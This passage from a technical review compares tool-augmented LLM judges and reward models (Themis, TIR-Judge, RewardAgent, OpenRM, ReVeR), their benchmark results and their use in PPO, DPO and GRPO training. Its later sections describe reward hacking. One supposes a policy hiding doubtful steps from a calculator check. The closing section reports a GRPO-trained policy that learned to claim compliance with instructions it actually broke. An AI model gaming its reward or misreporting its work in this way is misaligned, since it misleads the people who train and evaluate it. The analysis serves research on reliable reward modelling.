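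They compared it with judges that use different prompts. A simple prompt asks GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which answer is better. A longer one, from the Arena-Hard benchmark, has the model write its own answer first and then compare the two candidates with that answer, so this prompt resembles the missing control.

The clearest gains came on hard programming problems. For each of 310 competition problems, the researchers paired a correct solution with a failing program written by GPT-4. With the Arena-Hard prompt, the judge picked the correct program 38% of the time without tools and 72% with them. All the judges without tools did worse than guessing. Findeis and colleagues suggest that language models prefer text written by models like themselves. The same preference could affect Themis's Translator subset, where GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers, but training on labelled pairs should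 have corrected it.

On long factual answers, the prompt mattered nearly as much as the tools. The simple judge rose from 63% to 81% with tools, while the Arena-Hard prompt reached 78% without tools and 80% with them. A better prompt can therefore produce much of the gain that seems to come from searching.

Tools had mixed results on hard maths. On 116 school word problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the system with tools agreed with the labels only about 56% of the time, and the Arena-Hard judge without tools beat every version with them. These problems come from GSM8K, as does TARA's Calculator subset, where the plain Vicuna model scored at least 94%. The two sets aren't equally hard, but the contrast adds to the suspicion that TARA's wrong solutions are easy to recognise. On RewardMATH, another maths set, tools raised the Arena-Hard judge's score from 87.91% to 92.55%.

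Tools can also lower scores. On easy programming tasks, where strong judges already scored above 97%, the system lost up to nine points. Findeis and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a search engine and a code interpreter without the system's other steps, and found no notable gain on any of the four data sets they tried.

Xu and colleagues' study of TIR-Judge, a judge that runs code, includes the control that the Themis study lacks. TIR-Judge builds on the four- and eight-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. It reasons, writes a Python program, reads the output and continues, running at most three programs per judgement. It then scores a single answer or chooses between several.

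Unlike Themis, which imitates finished traces, TIR-Judge learns mainly by reinforcement learning on about 26,000 examples. A correct verdict gets a reward of 1 if the format is right and the programs ran without errors, and 0.1 if either condition fails. A wrong verdict gets 0. On questions about safety or general helpfulness, the judge does not get the full reward if it runs any code, which teaches it not to use code where it is unlikely to help. One version first imitates about 10,000 traces from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the other, TIR-Judge-Zero, learns only from its own successful attempts.

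Xu and colleagues cite the Themis paper among earlier judges with tools. They describe it as adding verifiable signals to preference data, mainly in "tool-use scenarios", which doesn't fit it well. TARA is built around tools, but its questions are ordinary ones about facts, sums and code. Xu and colleagues also write that most earlier work relies on prompting and doesn't train judges to use tools, but Themis is an exception. They claim to be the first to train a judge's reasoning and tool use together by reinforcement learning, which is compatible with Themis because it used supervised training.

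The main test is PPE Correctness, a set of questions on knowledge, maths, science, programming and following instructions. Each question comes with a right answer and a wrong one. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model and task | Qwen3 without code | Qwen3 with code, no further training | TIR-Judge-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, choosing between two answers | 60.4% | 60.8% | 76.3% |
| 8B, choosing between two answers | 65.5% | 65.7% | 75.7% |
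| 4B, scoring each answer alone | 60.6% | 59.1% | 69.8% |
| 8B, scoring each answer alone | 61.1% | 56.7% | 70.3% |

Access to code alone barely helped these small models, and it made them worse at scoring single answers, the task closest to what Themis does. The gains appeared only after training, which would have improved a judge without tools too, so the table alone can't show how much the code contributes.

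Xu and colleagues tested whether code execution helps by repeating the reinforcement learning on identical data with it switched off. The judge with code was more accurate on reasoning and on following instructions, while the judge without it was slightly better on chat and safety questions. They present these results in a chart without exact figures. This is the most direct evidence that a tool can add something beyond written reasoning, but the test covered only a code interpreter, not search or translation tools.

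A larger model can make up for the lack of a tool on some tasks. RRM-32B, a judge that reasons only in text, averaged 75.3% on PPE Correctness, about the same as TIR-Judge-Zero, which has an eighth to a quarter as many parameters. On CodeJudgeBench, where judges choose between programs, RRM-32B scored 76.3%, compared with 70.8% for the best version of TIR-Judge, even though only TIR-Judge can run code.

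## Using the scores in reinforcement learning, and what happens when tools fail

Li and colleagues also trained a policy with Themis, because ranking answer pairs well doesn't guarantee that a policy trained on the scores will improve. Their method, reinforcement learning from tool-augmented feedback (RLTAF), is ordinary RLHF with Themis as the reward model.

### Training the policy

The policy starts as Vicuna-7B, which Themis also builds on. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce the better answers to about 2,700 questions, 20% of TARA. The second stage trains the reward model, either Themis or the plain Vicuna model. The third stage uses proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train the policy on its own answers to about 5,400 other questions, another 40% of TARA.

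Li and colleagues don't say whether the reward models in this experiment were trained on the remaining 40% of TARA or on all of it. If they used all of it, Themis's training data included correct answers to the questions on which it later scored the policy, and its scores may have been more accurate there than on new questions.

PPO compares each answer's score with the score that a second network predicted for it. The difference is the advantage, A, which is positive for answers that did better than expected. For each token in the answer, PPO also computes ρ, the token's new probability divided by its probability before the update. It then adjusts the policy to increase this quantity:

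min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

PPO keeps each step small by clipping ρ to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a common setting, a token in a good answer adds nothing more to the objective once it is 20% more probable than before.

Themis's scores vary a lot between questions. It gave 38.81 to the answer on supply-side economics but only 1.48 to the sensible answer on perpetual motion. The pairwise loss never compares answers to different questions, so training doesn't put the scores on a common scale. PPO's second network can learn to predict higher scores for some questions, which partly corrects for these differences. Li and colleagues don't say whether they also rescaled the scores.

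### Perplexity and human preference

Li and colleagues use only one automatic measure of the policies, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a given text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Its inverse is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigns to the text's tokens.

| Model | Perplexity | Typical probability of the next token |
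|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 11.19 | 8.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 8.14 | 12.3% |
| After PPO with the plain reward model | 8.10 | 12.3% |
| After PPO with Themis | 7.88 | 12.7% |

Most of the drop in perplexity came from supervised fine-tuning. PPO with Themis lowered it by a further 0.26, and PPO with the plain reward model by 0.04. Both PPO runs included a text-prediction loss, which can lower perplexity regardless of the rewards. The difference between the two runs may come from the rewards, but Li and colleagues report only one figure for each and don't say which text they measured it on.

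Perplexity doesn't measure whether the policy's answers are correct. It depends on every token in the reference text, and most of those tokens are wording. Suppose a 100-token solution depends on one digit, and a model gives the right digit a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.9. This adds log 9, or about 2.2, to the total loss, which is 0.022 per token. Perplexity would rise only from 8.00 to about 8.18, although the model would now usually get the answer wrong. Slightly better predictions of the wording could cancel that rise. A policy can also reach the right answer in different words from the reference.

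Li and colleagues also had people compare answers from the two PPO policies on 200 test prompts in four domains. The policy trained with Themis did better in all four, with substantial gains on factual questions and arithmetic. The researchers give the average result as a "+32% win rate" in one place and as a win rate of 32% in another, without defining either.

If the 32% figure is the share of comparisons won, it means about 64 wins out of 200. The policy trained with the plain model must then have won fewer than 64, which leaves at least 73 ties. The strength of this result depends on the number of losses, because 64 wins to 60 losses could easily be chance, unlike 64 to 20. The plus sign suggests another reading, that wins exceeded losses by 32 percentage points, which would be a clear advantage. Neither reading means that 32% more answers were correct.

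The researchers don't report how many word problems each policy solved or how many of its programs passed their tests, although they could have counted because many TARA questions have known answers. They do show answers to a word problem. Marcus's car has 1,728 miles on it before a trip. He fills its empty 20-gallon tank twice and uses all the fuel, at 30 miles per gallon. The trip is 2 × 20 × 30 = 1,200 miles, so the car ends with 1,728 + 1,200 = 2,928 miles.

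The policy trained with Themis gets 2,928. The policy trained with the plain model also works out the 1,200 miles, but then divides by 30 for no reason. It gets 40, miscopies this as 400 miles in the next sentence, and adds 400 to 1,728 for a final answer of 2,128.

Themis's calculator probably wouldn't catch these errors, which are an unnecessary division and a number miscopied between two equations. The calculator checks whether the marked equations are true, and both 1200 / 30 = 40 and 1728 + 400 = 2128 are. Themis would have to identify the errors in its Rationale. The better answer could therefore come from Themis's written reasoning or, since this is a single example, from chance.

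Li and colleagues' other example asks how the moon formed. The policy trained with the plain reward model repeats itself and wrongly states that the moon is much older than the Earth. The policy trained with Themis gives a shorter answer that mentions a collision with a Mars-sized object. The researchers describe the general improvement as less repetition and more coherence, and a reward model doesn't need tools to judge either.

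### When a tool fails

A tool can return nothing, something irrelevant or something false. To handle empty results, Li and colleagues relied on having blanked 1% of the Observations in training. That is about 270 per epoch if each of TARA's roughly 27,000 training traces has one Observation.

The paper illustrates this result with a WikiSearch call that returns only an error message. The question is what the Chinese writing system is called, and the answer to be scored is "Standard Mandarin". Themis writes in its Rationale that Standard Mandarin is a spoken language, so the answer is wrong regardless of the failed search. This is a sensible way to handle the error, but it works only when the model can supply the fact without the tool, which it couldn't do after a failed weather lookup.

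In Li and colleagues' second example, the tool returns an irrelevant result. The question is why people have a fight-or-flight response when staying calm might work better. The answer describes the response and explains that it helps people survive by preparing the body to react quickly. Themis generates a Thought that this is well-established knowledge and no tool is needed, but then calls Google Search anyway and gets a dictionary entry for the word "none". Its Rationale mentions that the search gave no specific results and marks the answer down for not addressing the advantage of staying calm. The score is −2.45.

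Li and colleagues count this as a success because the bad result didn't lead Themis to a wrong verdict. But the Action contradicts the Thought, which was to skip the tool. The bad result, a dictionary entry for "none", was also easy to ignore. The verdict is debatable, since the answer does give a reason why the response is useful. A score of −2.45 is also hard to interpret without the score of a competing answer.

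False results are harder to handle. In another experiment, Li and colleagues altered the Observations in cases that Themis had judged correctly. One question asked about the weather in New York on 24 June 2023, and the answer, "Sunny", matched the weather service's result. The researchers changed the Observation to "Raining", so the answer now counted as wrong. They report "only a marginal decrease in accuracy" but give no figures. They conclude that Themis's judgements follow the tools, and repeat this in their conference slides.

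That conclusion holds if they also reversed the labels, as their description suggests, so that Themis had to reject "Sunny" to be right. If they had kept the original labels, the same small decrease would mean Themis mostly ignored the tool.

Elsewhere they claim that Themis can resist wrong tool results. The two claims are in tension, because "Raining" was a wrong result. Themis passed the first test by following it, but a real weather service with the same fault would have misled Themis.

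A judge should follow the tool when the tool has better information than the model's weights, as with the weather or the result of running a program. It should discount the result when it has good reason to think the tool failed, for example because the text is off topic or contradicts something well established. The judge can't detect a false but plausible weather report without a second source.

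To support both claims, an experiment would need to include missing, irrelevant and false tool results, both on questions the model can answer from its weights and on questions it can't. The scores should reverse when the weather report changes, but stay about the same when a search returns a dictionary entry or a page claiming that CERN discovered the Higgs boson in 1912. Li and colleagues' altered-Observation test covers one part of this design. Their two examples of failed calls illustrate other parts, but don't measure how often Themis gets such cases right.

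During reinforcement learning, a search engine that fails at random makes the scores noisier, which slows training. A failure that depends on how the answer is written is worse, because the policy can learn to cause it. For instance, if the calculator checks only marked equations, a policy could raise its scores by putting doubtful steps in ordinary sentences. Li and colleagues don't report whether their policy learned anything like this.

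### The cost of checking every answer

Themis's slower scoring matters most in reinforcement learning, where it must write a trace, usually with a tool call, for every answer the policy samples. One answer to each of 5,400 questions already requires thousands of calls, and current methods often sample several answers per question. Liu and Wang trained policies with their own judge, ReVeR, on 21,627 prompts with six answers each, or about 130,000 answers. ReVeR can run up to three programs per answer, for a maximum of about 390,000 runs.

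Calls can run in parallel, though a batch has to wait for its slowest answer. Some results can also be reused, such as Sydney's weather on a given date, but each new program or calculation needs its own check.

Li and colleagues call their work on reinforcement learning "preliminary" and say it needs more tasks and scenarios. Their experiment used one policy model and one training run per reward model, and they don't report how long it took.

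### Later designs and the policies they trained

Later researchers have reduced the overhead of tool use by using tools for fewer judgements and by making the judgements before training starts. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) did both in *Agentic Reward Modeling* with RewardAgent, which keeps an ordinary reward model, ArmoRM, and adds separate checks for facts and for explicit instructions such as a word limit. A language model selects which checks to run based on the question. The final score is the unweighted sum of ArmoRM's score and the results of the checks.

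To check facts, RewardAgent finds claims on which two answers disagree and gathers evidence only on those. To check whether an answer follows instructions, it writes a Python program for each requirement and runs it on the answer. By default, the evidence on facts comes from a language model's memory. Adding live Google results lowered average accuracy on Peng and colleagues' ranking tests from 72.5% to 70.3% with GPT-4o mini, and from 63.2% to 62.5% with smaller open models. They suggest that the search results contained noise or irrelevant text.

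The researchers considered reinforcement learning too resource-intensive and used direct preference optimization (DPO) instead. DPO trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs, so the judge scores all the answers before training starts. The policy, Zephyr-7B, wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 instructions, and the answers the judge scored highest and lowest for each instruction formed a pair.

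| Test | Before DPO | Pairs chosen by ArmoRM | Pairs chosen by RewardAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 54.8 | 51.6 | 55.3 |
| TruthfulQA, misconceptions | 39.5 | 44.4 | 48.5 |
| IFEval, checkable instructions | 43.3 | 52.7 | 58.2 |
| CELLO, complex instructions | 51.5 | 58.1 | 65.7 |

Training on ArmoRM's choices made the policy worse at TriviaQA. Training on RewardAgent's choices left it half a point above its starting level, so on this test the checks mainly prevented a loss. The gains were larger on following instructions, where the checks can run code. When the researchers instead drew pairs from an existing collection of other models' answers, the results were mixed, and ArmoRM's pairs gave the better policy on TruthfulQA and CELLO. RewardAgent was better than ArmoRM at picking the best of up to 32 answers on TriviaQA, IFEval and CELLO.

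Searching may help more if the judge has learned to search. In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained OpenRM, a seven-billion-parameter judge, to search Wikipedia and research papers before choosing between two long answers. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same question and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average.

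OpenRM earned a reward for choosing the right answer, and a smaller extra one if it had also used the right tool. Without the tool reward, OpenRM stopped searching and guessed. When it could earn the tool reward even with a wrong choice, it searched far too much. Themis is trained to copy finished traces, so it has no such incentives, but it also can't learn from its own attempts which searches help.

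OpenRM chose correctly on 91.3% of test pairs built like its training pairs. RM-R1, a judge without tools, reached 68.0% after training on the same data. The gap was much smaller between policies trained with the two judges. Hu and colleagues used each judge to select pairs for DPO and tested the resulting policies on TruthfulQA, MMLU-Pro (a broad test of knowledge and reasoning) and TriviaQA. The seven-billion-parameter policy averaged 45.9% before DPO, 47.1% with RM-R1 and 48.0% with OpenRM. On TriviaQA, the policy trained with OpenRM scored 50.1%, level with its score before DPO and below the 51.5% reached with RM-R1.

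Liu and Wang's ReVeR uses tools more selectively. One model reads only the instruction and writes a list of criteria for a judge to apply. Some are hard rules, which an answer either meets or fails, and others are principles, which the judge scores from 0 to 100. The judge runs Python to check mechanical criteria, such as word counts, and assesses the rest by reading the answer. The total score is the number of hard rules met plus a fraction below 1 for the principles.

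One prompt asks for a college recommendation containing the letter p at least 15 times. A program counts 16 in the first answer and 13 in the second. The first answer meets three of the four hard rules and gets 10 out of 100 on the single principle, for a score of 3 + 10/101, or about 3.10. The second meets two rules and scores 2.00. Rubric-ARM, a judge without tools, had the same rule about the letter p but preferred the second answer every time.

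ReVeR also has explicit rules for failed tools. Each program has three seconds to run, and the judge can use its remaining calls to repair one that fails. If the judge still lacks evidence for a hard rule, the answer gets no credit for that rule. In the traces that ReVeR learned from, where the teacher model had only one call, 29% of programs failed.

When ReVeR picked the best of 16 answers, a policy's IFEval score rose by 9.8 points over a single answer, compared with 6.1 for the best competing judge. Liu and Wang then trained policies from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four different judges. These included two versions of ReVeR, one trained by imitation alone and one whose criteria writer was trained further by reinforcement learning.

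| Judge | Ranking accuracy | Policy average, DPO | Policy average, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | – | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| Rubric-RM, no tools | 63.9% | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM, no tools | 66.3% | 55.5 | 51.8 |
| ReVeR, imitation only | 68.1% | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| ReVeR, with reinforcement learning | 69.1% | 57.4 | 57.4 |

ReVeR ranked answers best and produced the best policies, but more accurate ranking didn't always lead to a better policy. Rubric-ARM ranks answers more accurately than Rubric-RM, yet under GRPO its policy ended up 3.3 points below Rubric-RM's and also below the starting policy. Rubric-ARM's policy had learned to claim that it was following instructions. Of its 541 answers on IFEval, 56 ended with an explicit claim of compliance, compared with one from the starting policy. On another test it broke 63% of the rules about capital letters, up from 4%. Its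 score in general chat comparisons still rose from 52.9 to 62.0, although most of that gain disappeared after a correction for style.

A judge that only reads an answer can treat the answer's claim to have followed the instructions as evidence that it did. ReVeR counts words with a program, so such a claim can't change the count. But the lack of a tool can't be the whole explanation, because Rubric-RM also has none and its policy made only one such claim on IFEval. The judges also differ in how they were trained and in whether they score answers singly or in pairs, and Liu and Wang trained each policy only once. Rubric-ARM's policy improved on the starting model when trained with DPO. But under GRPO the policy kept writing new answers for the judge to score, so it had many more chances to produce answers that the judge would wrongly reward.
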